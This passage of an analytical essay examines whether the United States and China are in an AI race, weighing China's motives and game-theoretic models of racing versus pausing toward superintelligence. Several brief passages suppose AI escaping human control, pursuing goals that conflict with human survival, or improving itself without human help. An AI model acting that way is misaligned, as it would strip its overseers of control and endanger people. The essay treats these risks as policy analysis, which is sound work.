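| Productivity | Targets for use, cheap models, support for robots and factories | Priority for frontier research with no near-term use |
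| Profit | Spending that follows paying customers | Heavy spending on services that earn little |

### Displacing the United States

The State Council's 2017 plan is the best documentary evidence that China means to displace the United States in AI. It set the goal of world leadership in AI five years before the American chip controls of 2022, so the goal can't have been a reaction to them. But a country can want to lead without wanting to push a rival out. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee that the plan is geared towards bringing AI into manufacturing, healthcare, research, education and government services (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, 2026).

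American Global Strategies' *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China* makes the fuller case that China aims to displace the United States. The consultancy, co-founded by Trump's former national security adviser Robert O'Brien, argues that the Communist Party ties victory in AI to "national rejuvenation" and expects the winner to be in a position to supplant the United States. It quotes no party document as evidence of this belief. The paper says Beijing directs private innovation from above, gives away strong models to win users, and spreads its equipment and standards through the Digital Silk Road, its programme for building digital infrastructure abroad. Its description of top-down direction fits chips better than models, which private investors mostly fund.

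China spends about a sixth as much as America on AI infrastructure, but this is weaker evidence that it isn't trying to displace America than it first appears, because a chip shortage has held its spending back. Spending doubled in 2026 as the supply improved. How China uses its computing power is more informative. A government seeking a decisive lead quickly would concentrate its best chips in a few places, but Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* finds no concerted move by Beijing to do so. Local governments have instead built their own computing centres, often with chips that laboratories don't want, while DeepSeek didn't have enough chips. A government that prioritised frontier AI would be unlikely to have allowed this.

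A looser version of the displacement argument passes this test. According to JPMorganChase's geopolitics centre, the United States is betting that the most capable models will bring an unassailable strategic advantage, while China is betting that widespread use will matter more. If Chinese companies become the main suppliers of AI infrastructure in the developing world, China gains data, influence over technical standards and political leverage. China could then seek dominance by offering cheap models and exporting complete systems, without racing to build the most capable models.

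Xi has made offers that fit this theory. He opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. Ma (2026), in *Xi Jinping warns against creating ‘new historical injustices’ in AI era*, read this as a push to make AI a pillar of geopolitical strategy. In his speech (*Full text*, 2026), Xi hails a new Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization and promises joint AI centres with six regional blocs and a weather-warning system for 30 countries. He also says AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country" and objects to "overstretching the national security concept", an objection plainly aimed at American controls.

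A speech to foreign guests is poor evidence of private aims, and the promises are small. Xi offered developing countries 5,000 training places, or a thousand a year. Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent are expanding their AI cloud services in emerging markets, but Rhodium found Chinese providers almost absent from the global market. Any leverage China gets from exporting whole systems is therefore mostly still to come.

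American Global Strategies and Chan both describe China as pushing for AI adoption, giving away capable models and selling AI services abroad. They disagree about the purpose, and the exports don't show who is right, because a company looking for customers would do the same things.

### Insurance against being cut off

State money is concentrated in chips and servers, where China depends most on foreign suppliers, rather than in the laboratories that build models. This pattern would be expected if the investment were meant as insurance against losing access to those suppliers.

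Chan attributes the urgency of China's chip programme to two rounds of American restrictions. The first Trump administration stopped Huawei from using TSMC's factories and kept ASML's most advanced chipmaking machines out of China, and the Biden administration imposed chip controls in 2022 and 2023. Chinese policymakers responded by trying to build nearly the whole supply chain at home. Before 2023 Nvidia had at least 90% of China's AI chip market. By 2025 Chinese suppliers had 41%, and Huawei accounted for about half of their sales. SMIC, Hua Hong and foundries linked to Huawei aim to raise advanced production from 20,000 wafers a year to 100,000 within two years.

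China's spending on chips could be meant to insure against losing foreign supply or to overtake the United States, since better chips would help with both. The rules on domestic chips are a better test because the two aims conflict there. Beijing steers state-funded data centres towards Huawei and smaller suppliers, which makes computing more expensive for Chinese companies. A government that cared most about reaching the frontier first would want its laboratories to have the best chips that Washington would let them buy. Beijing has accepted slower progress now in return for a supply that nobody can cut off. That suggests the aim is insurance, although a patient government might accept the same delay to overtake America later.

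China's chip effort began before American controls made it more urgent, so insurance against those controls doesn't explain how it began. SMIC dates from 2000, and in 2014 China already had a plan to lead the world in every major segment of the chip industry by 2030.

### Raising productivity at home

China's official plans are mostly about using AI. Transformer found no reference to AGI or superintelligence in the AI+ plan, whose most urgent aims are to boost the economy and cope with an ageing population. The plan resembles Internet+, a 2015 initiative to spread online services across industries. The 15th Five-Year Plan mentions general AI only as something whose "development paths" China will explore. The NDRC has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, and Xi cited the same three inventions in Shanghai. These technologies made whole economies richer, and no single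 country kept all the gains.

In *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, says that Xi sees AI as an aid to a huge number of industries. Sheehan also says that China's leaders now care about AI far more than any other technology, so a focus on productivity doesn't imply a lack of ambition. The two go together in robotics. Embodied AI is a key target of a new $138 billion national venture fund, and the robot maker Unitree said it built more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. China already makes the batteries, sensors and motors that such machines need.

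Published plans are limited evidence, since a government with a secret superintelligence programme would leave it out of them. They still matter because officials act on them, whatever the Politburo privately hopes for. For example, a mayor whose superiors count AI applications will produce them.

Beijing also wants more from AI at home than productivity. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that officials want widespread use that they can monitor and steer. The Chinese state already uses AI to track citizens' movements and communications. The party would have reason to fund some of this even if it added nothing to economic output.

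### What the companies want

The companies' models still earn little, so profit explains their spending only if they expect to profit years from now. This explanation is hard to test, because almost any loss can be described as an investment in the future. But the recent price rises and the trial of paid subscriptions for Doubao suggest that the companies want customers to pay eventually.

Some heads of Chinese laboratories also say they want to build AGI for its own sake. DeepSeek's founder, Liang, is the most convincing. Thompson takes the leaked transcript of the company's investor meeting as proof of devotion to AGI. Liang then put a large sum into the company's funding round, which is much stronger evidence than the transcript.

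Earlier in 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI the company's primary objective, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025). In September he announced a roadmap to superintelligence. The roadmap is partly a sales pitch, because Alibaba rents out computing power and would profit from a superintelligence that needed enormous data centres.

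Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson that Chinese firms take AGI more seriously than most people believe. DeepSeek and Moonshot both name it as their goal. But Chorzempa thinks the laboratories see themselves as fast followers, content to let the Americans solve the hard problems of security and of making AI do what people intend, and then build on the answers.

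Funding for these ambitions has grown quickly. Transformer played them down by comparing the roughly $2 billion that Zhipu had raised with the $13 billion that Microsoft alone had put into OpenAI. But in 2026 Zhipu and its peers together raised many times that $2 billion. They still have far less money than their American rivals, but now enough for their stated aims to be taken seriously.

State and company motives can therefore differ without conflicting. A data centre in Inner Mongolia full of Huawei chips can give the NDRC economic stimulus and protection against American controls, help the local mayor meet a target, and earn rent for its operator. A laboratory might use it to train a model that its founder hopes will lead to AGI. None of these is the building's one real purpose. The differences matter only when someone has to choose between the motives, as with the domestic-chip rules,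 where the state's priorities prevailed.

### Why Chinese companies give models away

Chinese laboratories have business reasons to publish their models' weights, even though doing so costs them revenue. A laboratory short of chips can't serve the whole world from its own servers, but other people can run an open model on theirs. Open models also appeal to customers who would never send their data to a Chinese company.

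Free models attract developers, too. Chan reports that models adapted from Chinese originals have outpaced those adapted from American ones, and that Airbnb's customer-service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. Alibaba could benefit because developers who like Qwen may rent its cloud to run it. DeepSeek has no comparable cloud business, so openness brings it mainly reputation and recruits.

The state benefits in other ways. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge, and the researcher Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China in September 2025 that open models earn China goodwill abroad and a worldwide community of developers building on Chinese work, and they expect official support to continue for that reason. American Global Strategies sees free Chinese models as an attempt to turn AI into a cheap commodity. Both views can be right. When a free model does a job well enough, American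 companies can't charge much for it, and their data centres take longer to pay for themselves. That would hurt American companies even if nobody in Beijing had planned it.

The openness of Chinese models is evidence against a secret sprint to superintelligence. A state that expected the first superintelligence to bring lasting control of the world would not let its companies post their best work online. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that the AI contest so far lacks the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. But no open Chinese model has yet led the field, so publishing them has given American laboratories few capabilities they didn't already have. Stronger evidence would come from whether a Chinese laboratory publishes a model that takes the lead, or one as good at breaking into computers as Anthropic's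 Mythos.

### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to get to AGI first, as Rendall and colleagues recount. The recommendation gave official support to the idea of a race, but it concerned what America should do and is not evidence of what China is doing. Earlier, in 2017, OpenAI's Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", according to a *New Yorker* report that Transformer cites. One of the officials later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch for government funding.

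Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's policy chief under President Biden, argues that the United States and China are in several AI races rather than one. In *The Myth of the AI Race* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2026), he writes that they are competing over the best models, computing infrastructure, global standards and the use of AI in physical systems, and that a lead in one doesn't automatically bring a lead in the others. He considers the most plausible result to be "an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity", with America ahead in advanced services and China in cheap technology, robots and factories. Kahl and Mitre counted at least five separate races in an earlier piece, *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*.

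Chan also sees several races and says outright that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI. Chinese companies work on efficiency, adoption and robots partly because Beijing favours them and partly because the companies lack chips and capital. The second reason weakens the argument, because a company that makes efficient models for lack of chips may behave differently once it can get them. The jump in Chinese spending in 2026 suggests that some already do. The races also overlap, since a robot or factory system improves when the model that runs it does.

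Ó hÉigeartaigh's chapter *The most dangerous fiction* goes furthest, describing the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance as "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote. Ó hÉigeartaigh accepts that AI might one day give whoever leads in it a durable advantage, but argues that China isn't acting on that belief. In The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke wrote that most of Beijing's influential advisers doubted AGI was imminent and that there was no sign of a Manhattan Project-style investment. Transformer's article makes a similar case, but it draws on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, so the two aren't independent.

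By September 2026, Thompson found experts less certain that China was uninterested in AGI. Chinese researchers were publishing more papers on "L5" AI, systems that could govern their own improvement without human help. Laboratory leaders had begun to talk openly about this idea, which English-speaking researchers call recursive self-improvement. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called self-improvement "a very plain idea", according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026).

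In mid-November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI whose goals conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival. Sheehan called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Some readers took it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. The article shows that people near the top of the party now discuss superintelligence seriously. It describes superintelligence as a danger and doesn't mention any benefit to developing it first, but it doesn't call for slowing down either.

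Chinese and American researchers may mean different things by "AGI". The Chinese term translates more directly as "general-purpose AI", which could describe a versatile tool. Zhu Songchun, who heads a Beijing institute for general AI, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award in computing, both argue that true AGI must act in the physical world. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, whom Thompson quotes, finds that Chinese researchers tend to expect AGI to emerge slowly, through robots, while Americans imagine a sudden jump in capability driven by software. She suspects that each side's vision reflects what it already has, which is factories in China and chips in America. These different expectations could make each side slow to recognise what the other is building. Zhipu's plan for a self-training model, however, is much closer to the American idea.

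On this evidence, several Chinese companies are trying to build AGI, but the Chinese state is not visibly racing to superintelligence. The conclusion about the state is less certain because it rests on public documents and the lack of any large project that outsiders could detect. An American-style programme would be hard to hide because it would need hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, which China is known to be short of, but a smaller programme would be easier to conceal.

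### Whether American talk of a race could start one

Rendall and colleagues warn that even if China isn't racing now, it may feel compelled to start if the idea of a race takes hold. There are signs of this in Chinese debate. In July 2026 an academic called the contest a "knockout game" that China can't afford to lose, and warned that falling behind could weaken its position on Taiwan (*Why AI race with US is a ‘knockout game’ China cannot afford to lose*, Zhou, 2026). American talk of a race can also undercut Chinese advocates of caution. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai when the White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. She told Transformer that a Chinese participant at a meeting there said the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, had made it very hard to argue for safety measures in China.

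However, American rhetoric alone doesn't seem to have changed Beijing's course so far. A month after the Action Plan, the State Council launched AI+, which set targets for adoption. Chinese policy changed far more after the chip controls, which hurt Chinese companies. If the United States does provoke a Chinese sprint, the trigger seems more likely to be new restrictions or a visible crash programme than more rhetoric about winning.

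### Intentions and capabilities

Another reply is that China's motives hardly matter. American planners have to consider what a Chinese model could do, and that doesn't depend on whether Liang built it out of scientific ambition or a general ordered it. The Chinese state could also take control of a private laboratory's work later. The argument is strongest for those who hold what Amadori and colleagues call the dominance doctrine, the belief that whoever first builds superintelligence could quickly gain overwhelming power over everyone else. On that view, a company that built superintelligence for profit would give its government as much power as a planned state project would.

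The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has said that losing AI to China would mean it was "all over". Sheehan doubts that a lead in AI would be so decisive, and told Thompson that specialists in nuclear security find it hard to believe that superintelligence would let one country disarm another. If they are right, a Chinese lead would be a serious problem for the United States but not a final defeat, and it would have time to find out what Beijing meant to do with that lead.

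Capabilities take years to build, and a country's motives affect which ones it builds and how it responds to pressure. If Beijing funds chips mainly as insurance, tighter American controls will make it spend more on them, while relaxing the controls won't make it stop if its main aim is to displace the United States.

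## How an arms race works, and when the idea fits AI

Suppose tighter American chip controls lead China to spend more on its own chips, and Chinese progress then leads Washington to tighten the controls again. Each government would be increasing its effort in response to the other's. This causal link distinguishes an arms race from two countries that happen to be growing at the same time, and it is the hardest part to prove.

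### The security dilemma

Two states can end up in an arms race even if neither wants a fight. In a security dilemma, one state takes steps to feel safer, those steps make its rival less safe, and the rival responds. The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the best-known account of this in 1978. The dilemma is worst when outsiders can't tell defence from attack, which is often the case with AI. For example, a model that can find flaws in a country's own software can also find them in other countries' software.

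*Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) gives an example from the First World War. Germany took an interest in chemical weapons partly because it feared French work on poison gas. Both sides ended up with a weapon that increased soldiers' suffering without giving either side a significant military advantage.

Making a rival less secure isn't always a mistake, however. Scharre cites Charles Glaser, a scholar of arms races, who points out that it can deter an attack. The harm comes if the rival responds in a way that leaves both states poorer or less safe. Glaser thinks a state should sometimes arm even though it knows its rival will follow. Whether a state should arm therefore depends a good deal on how strongly its rival would respond.

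### Richardson's equations

The British physicist Lewis Fry Richardson tried to put that response into numbers. Richardson was a Quaker who began writing equations for the causes of war while serving in an ambulance unit during the First World War. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, gives the arms race model as a pair:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x and y are the two countries' levels of arms, and dx/dt is how fast x is changing. The number k measures how strongly the first country reacts to the second's arms. Richardson called the number a "fatigue", because the arms a country already has are a burden that slows further growth. He called the number g "grievance", a constant push that doesn't depend on the rival's arms. The corresponding numbers for the second country are l, b and h.

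In an example with two identical countries, a = 0.5, g = 10 and both start from zero. If k is below 0.5, growth stops at 10 ÷ (0.5 − k), where grievance and reaction together offset fatigue.

| Reaction k | Level after 2 years | Level after 20 years | Where it settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 14 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.4 | 18 | 86 | 100 |
| 0.6 | 22 | 639 | Nowhere |

Above k = 0.5, each country's reaction outweighs its fatigue and spending grows without limit. A small change in k, from 0.4 to 0.6, turns an expensive rivalry into a runaway one. But after two years, spending has reached only 18 in the first case and 22 in the second, and an observer with patchy data could hardly tell them apart. The same difficulty may apply to the boom in AI data centres, which is only a few years old.

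One country reacting strongly to its rival is not enough to cause a runaway race. Spending settles as long as the product of the two countries' restraint terms (a × b) is greater than the product of their reaction terms (k × l). For example, if one country has a reaction term of 0.6 and the other 0.1, their arms level off at about 58 and 32.

Richardson said his equations only described "what people would do if they did not stop to think". He tested them on the two alliances that went to war in 1914, whose military spending had grown exponentially since 1908, and took that growth as support. But Smith points out that the same growth could come from pressures inside each country, such as a powerful arms industry, or from both sides reacting to somebody else. Later researchers who tried to estimate the equations from spending data have found little evidence of a stable relationship. India and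 Pakistan looked like an exception from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern seems to have broken down at about the time both went nuclear.

For AI, the question is how large k is, and the spending figures don't settle it. Chinese investment jumped in 2026 partly because the supply of chips improved, and American companies, which spend far more, are also competing with one another. Spending could rise for these reasons even if k between the two countries were small.

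China's clearest response to the US came after the chip controls, which in Richardson's terms look more like a grievance than a rival's arms. A bigger grievance raises the level at which spending settles but can't make it grow without limit. On this evidence, k, the strength of one side's reaction to the other's arms, is probably small for investment. It may be larger for policy, since officials in each country justify their plans by citing the other, though doing so doesn't require them to spend anything.

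*Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (2026) adds a reaction time to Richardson's equations and finds that enough delay in bureaucracy, intelligence and logistics can destabilise an arms race, whatever the two sides intend. Chip factories involve delays of this kind. Even if Washington dropped the 2022 controls tomorrow, years later China would still be opening plants that it planned in response to them.

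Richardson's model also has no point at which one side wins. Smith reports an argument by Dagobert Brito and Michael Intriligator that the model fails for military technologies with increasing returns, where each addition is worth more than the last. AI may be one of these technologies if AI systems speed up the development of better ones. Researchers who design models for AI usually assume a prize for coming first and study how much danger the competitors will accept to win it.

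### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of this kind. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

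A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues solved the model for different levels of knowledge. With µ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Competitors | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
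|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, more teams and more hostility make a disaster more likely, as expected. The effect of information is less obvious. If a team knows nothing about its position, cutting safety a little only slightly improves its chance of winning, and it adds risk in every case where the team would have won anyway. With two teams and µ = 2, the cut isn't worth making.

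When every team's capability is public, the leading team knows exactly how much safety it can keep without being overtaken. Its best choice is a safety level equal to its lead divided by enmity. With enmity at 1, a team with a lead of 0.3 accepts a 70% chance of disaster, and a team with a lead of 0.1 accepts a 90% chance. The risk therefore rises as the lead shrinks. Published estimates put Chinese laboratories a few months behind American ones, and in this model such a small gap would make the race more dangerous.

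The result depends on teams choosing once, without ever seeing each other's choices. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms continuously adjust their speed and observe each other. Safety research advances at a fixed pace, and whenever the more capable firm gets ahead of that research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can do better by changing only its own choice. If the risk is low, the only equilibrium of the kind the paper mainly studies is for both firms to race. At middling risk, racing and restraint can each be an equilibrium, and at high risk, racing no longer is one. Under restraint, the firm behind keeps going until it catches up, while the leader pauses at a chosen distance beyond what safety research can handle. Faster safety research and more patient firms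 both make restraint easier, but even very fast safety research doesn't rule out a race.

Fudenberg and Koh find that secrecy makes restraint harder, which seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues. A firm that can hide new capabilities until release can build a lead before its rival can react, so it gains more by cheating. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) reaches a related result for firms that would stop if and only if their rivals did. When these firms can't monitor each other well, they fall into a war of attrition, in which each keeps going in the hope that the other will quit first.

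The difference depends on whether a competitor can keep adjusting to what it learns. A competitor that can choose only once has reason to hurry when it learns that its rival is close behind, while one that can keep adjusting can reward a rival that slows down and punish one that doesn't. The United States and China do keep adjusting, so Fudenberg and Koh's version fits them better, and they think their results might apply to the two countries as well as to firms. But benchmark scores mostly show how close the rival is and are a poor guide to whether it is holding anything back.

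### When a pause can pay

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a disaster is never worse for a team than losing to a bitter enemy. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, drop that limit. Two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, each choose once between racing to superintelligence and pausing to make it safe. Racing carries a 15% risk of losing control, and pausing carries none but costs speed. The result depends on four quantities:

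- The capability gap, Δ, is the frontrunner's lead in things such as compute, research and economic size.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. A state gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if its rival does.
- The cost of lost control, C, falls on both states whoever built the system, so each gets −C. It can be greater than 1.
- Uncertainty, σ, determines how reliably a lead turns into victory.

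If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), where e is about 2.718. This is 50% when the two are level. A state that races while the other pauses gets a boost that is larger when σ is small. For level states with σ = 0.1, the lone racer wins 82% of the time.

Roussel and colleagues name four possible outcomes. In "Preemption", it is stable only for both states to race. In "Trust", it is stable for both to race or for both to pause. In "Subversion", the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. In "Safe Harmony", both pause.

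A simplified game shows where the first two come from. It is not the published model, because it assumes that the two states are level and that a lone racer always wins. The payoffs are then easy to work out:

- If both pause, each has an even chance of 1 or 1 − W, which averages 1 − W/2.
- If only one races, it gets 0.85 − 0.15C and the other gets 0.85(1 − W) − 0.15C.
- If both race, each gets 0.85(1 − W/2) − 0.15C.

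If the rival pauses, racing is better only if 0.85 − 0.15C is greater than 1 − W/2. This requires C to be below about 2.33 when W = 1, and below about 0.67 when W = 0.5. If the rival races, the risk of catastrophe is 15% whatever the state does, so racing is always the best reply as long as winning has any value.

With W = 1, the payoffs on either side of the threshold look like this:

| What the states do | Payoff if C = 1 | Payoff if C = 4 |
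|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 each | 0.50 each |
| One races alone | 0.70 for the racer, −0.15 for the other | 0.25 for the racer, −0.60 for the other |
| Both race | 0.275 each | −0.175 each |

At C = 1, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer a joint pause to a joint race. At C = 4, each state does better by pausing if it expects its rival to pause, and by racing if it expects its rival to race. A joint pause and a joint race are then both stable, and which one occurs depends on what each state believes about the other.

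### How a lead changes the game

In the full model, a lone racer doesn't always win, and one state can be ahead. The formulas in Roussel and colleagues' appendix give these ranges of C for W = 1 and σ = 0.1:

| Frontrunner's chance if both make the same choice | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| 73% | Below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | Above 4.3 |
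| 88% | Below 1.4 | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

Roussel and colleagues say that Preemption is strongest when the two states are evenly matched, but their formulas only partly support this. A joint race is possible over the widest range of catastrophe severity when the states are level, but a joint pause is also stable over much of that range. Racing is the only stable result over a wider range when one state has a moderate lead, because the laggard will then give up its chance of overtaking only if it fears a worse catastrophe.

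A large lead makes the frontrunner willing to pause alone, and the laggard may then take advantage. Opponents of an American pause fear this. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some evidence that people behave this way. Participants chose between safe and unsafe development, and those who were behind leaned more towards the unsafe option. Participants also responded to what their opponent had just done. They were not governments and had far less at stake, but the experiment is a reason to doubt that a bigger American lead would by itself make China more careful.

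### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

The case with C = 1 is a prisoner's dilemma. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The usual argument for racing has this form: Americans might like to stop, but China would carry on, so America can't stop. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, attributes the argument to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, among others.

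The case with C = 4 is a trust dilemma, in which a state cheats on an agreement only if it thinks the other side is cheating. Good enough inspection could therefore be sufficient to make an agreement hold. In a prisoner's dilemma, a state will cheat even when it knows that the other side is complying, so an agreement needs penalties large enough to change the payoffs.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. They start from the assumptions of people who want America to race, which are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. If those assumptions are right, they argue, a rival that saw itself losing would have reason to attack the leader's data centres or chip factories before the leader could build it. Rendall and colleagues add that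 a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

A system that could defeat a great power's military would also threaten the state that built it if that state lost control of it. If the state kept control, the few people in charge of the system would have enormous power over their fellow citizens. Katzke and Futerman therefore think an American victory in such a race could destroy the democracy it was supposed to protect.

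They accept that a rational state might still race. In their example, the United States estimates a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States holds back. It considers a Chinese victory as bad as losing control, so it builds because that is the smaller risk. Better inspection could reverse the decision by reducing the risk of China building superintelligence to below 10%.

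In the simplified game with W = 1, a state needs to be about 94% sure that its rival is really pausing before it pauses too if C is 2.5, 63% sure if C is 4 and 27% sure if C is 10. Katzke and Futerman likewise argue that even very imperfect inspection can be enough when a race would be terrible for everyone. Their illustrative payoffs give 10 to each state for joint restraint, 1 to each for a joint race, 2 to a lone racer and 0 to its rival. With those payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees even about an 11% chance that the other will. That threshold is so low almost entirely because joint restraint is valued at 10, which anyone who favours racing would dispute.

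Inspectors may also learn military secrets while they check for violations. Katzke and Futerman therefore think that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to work, since its civilian and military uses look alike and both are widespread. They expect a superintelligence project to stand out, because it would need the largest data centres and the economy wouldn't yet depend on it. This is the weakest part of their argument, because the companies that say they want AGI also sell their current models, and they can use the same chips to train the next model and to serve customers. An inspector would have to tell a dangerous training run from an ordinary commercial one. Katzke and Futerman concede in a footnote that control would be harder if training were spread over many sites or needed much less computing power.

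Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, have modelled both the incentives to race and the conditions for cooperation. According to Roussel and colleagues, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, takes account of the returns that states earn on the way to AGI. These returns make pausing less attractive, because every improved model is useful even if nobody ever reaches AGI. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that adding shared risks that build up over time, such as misuse and misalignment, could create conditions for cooperation. The two camps disagree mostly about which payoffs to count, and would reach the same answer if they used the same ones.

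### The assumed numbers

The 15% risk is a judgement call. Roussel and colleagues point to surveys of AI researchers, in which between 38% and 51% of respondents saw at least a one-in-ten chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. Respondents to an older survey put the combined chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31%, while typical estimates for extinction alone are around 5%. None of these surveys measured how much risk a government adds by racing instead of pausing, which is the input the model requires.

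In the simplified game, the threshold is W/(2q) − 1, where q is the risk from racing. With W = 1, the threshold is 9 at a 5% risk and 0.67 at a 30% risk, so the same government could reasonably race or pause depending on which survey's estimate its advisers used.

The model also assumes that a pause removes all the risk. If pausing still left a 5% chance of catastrophe, the threshold with W = 1 would rise from 2.33 to 3.75. In the published formulas, somebody always wins the prize even when both states pause, so a "moratorium" in this model is a slow but risk-free route to superintelligence. A real ban might delay the prize for decades or prevent anyone from ever winning it, which would make pausing less attractive to a government that badly wanted to win.

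Roussel and colleagues treat uncertainty similarly. They describe σ as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible at all, and report that more doubt favours a pause. But in their formulas, a higher σ only weakens the link between being ahead and winning and reduces the boost from racing. When the states are level, raising σ from 0.1 to 0.2 cuts a lone racer's chance of winning from 82% to 68%, which makes racing less attractive.

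W and C are even harder to estimate because they describe what leaders believe. The US Treasury secretary's remark that losing AI to China would mean it was "all over" implies a W close to 1. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) questions whether winning would bring a decisive advantage and argues that racing makes rivals more likely to race. Dung is also one of Roussel's co-authors, so the two papers are not fully independent. Two of Roussel's other co-authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. These ties don't affect the algebra, but they are a reason to examine the choice of numbers closely.

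The two governments may also disagree about W. Suppose both put C at 1.5, but Washington thinks W is 1 and Beijing thinks it is 0.5. In the simplified game, Washington will race whatever Beijing does. Beijing would join a pause, but it races because Washington does. One government's belief in a winner-takes-all contest is therefore enough to produce a race, and an outside observer might conclude that both wanted to race.

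Roussel and colleagues think that perceived C is rising, and cite open letters, polls and the safety summits of 2023 and 2024. These show that researchers and the public have become more worried, but they are much weaker evidence about the officials who would make the decision. Since 2025, American policy documents have focused more on dominance than on losing control.

### Whether AI is an arms race at all

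Scharre objects to the whole comparison. He argues that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internal combustion engine, not a weapon. Such technologies change the balance of power, but largely by making some countries richer. Between 1830 and 1890, output per person more than doubled in Britain and Germany but rose 7% in Russia, which industrialised late.

Scharre tests the "arms race" label against political scientist Michael Wallace's 1979 definition. For Wallace, an arms race takes place between countries of roughly comparable strength whose foreign and defence policies depend heavily on each other. Both must increase military spending by more than 10% a year, compared with the usual 4 or 5%, because of the rivalry and not domestic politics. The United States and China arguably meet the conditions about their relationship, but Scharre found that they did not meet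 the spending condition. An outside estimate put the Pentagon's spending on AI research at $5 billion in 2020, or 0.7% of its budget. In a more recent interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre put AI's share of the budget at roughly 1% and called the contest an "adoption competition".

AI's small share of the military budget is good evidence that AI isn't driving total military spending, but weaker evidence that there is no race in AI itself, because spending on something can double every year and still be small. By Wallace's test, two countries could compete frantically over a cheap but decisive weapon without being in an arms race.

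Most scholars nevertheless side with Scharre about AI as a whole. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and finds broad agreement that the overall competition is not an arms race. Many writers prefer the term "technology race", though they accept that it could include an arms race in military uses of AI. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) goes further and argues that arms-race dynamics in military AI are already observable, as countries test systems in smaller wars and share what they learn. That claim covers drones and battlefield software, which are a small part of what American and Chinese companies are building.

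In reply to the objection, Katzke and Futerman agree that if AI spreads gradually through the economy, other countries can keep up and nobody gains a decisive advantage. But they argue that a superintelligence that arrived suddenly and could defeat nuclear deterrence would give the first state to have it something very like a weapon. On this view, whether AI resembles electricity or the atomic bomb depends on how fast the last stage of its development goes. Nobody knows yet how fast that will be, and the US and Chinese governments may be making different guesses.

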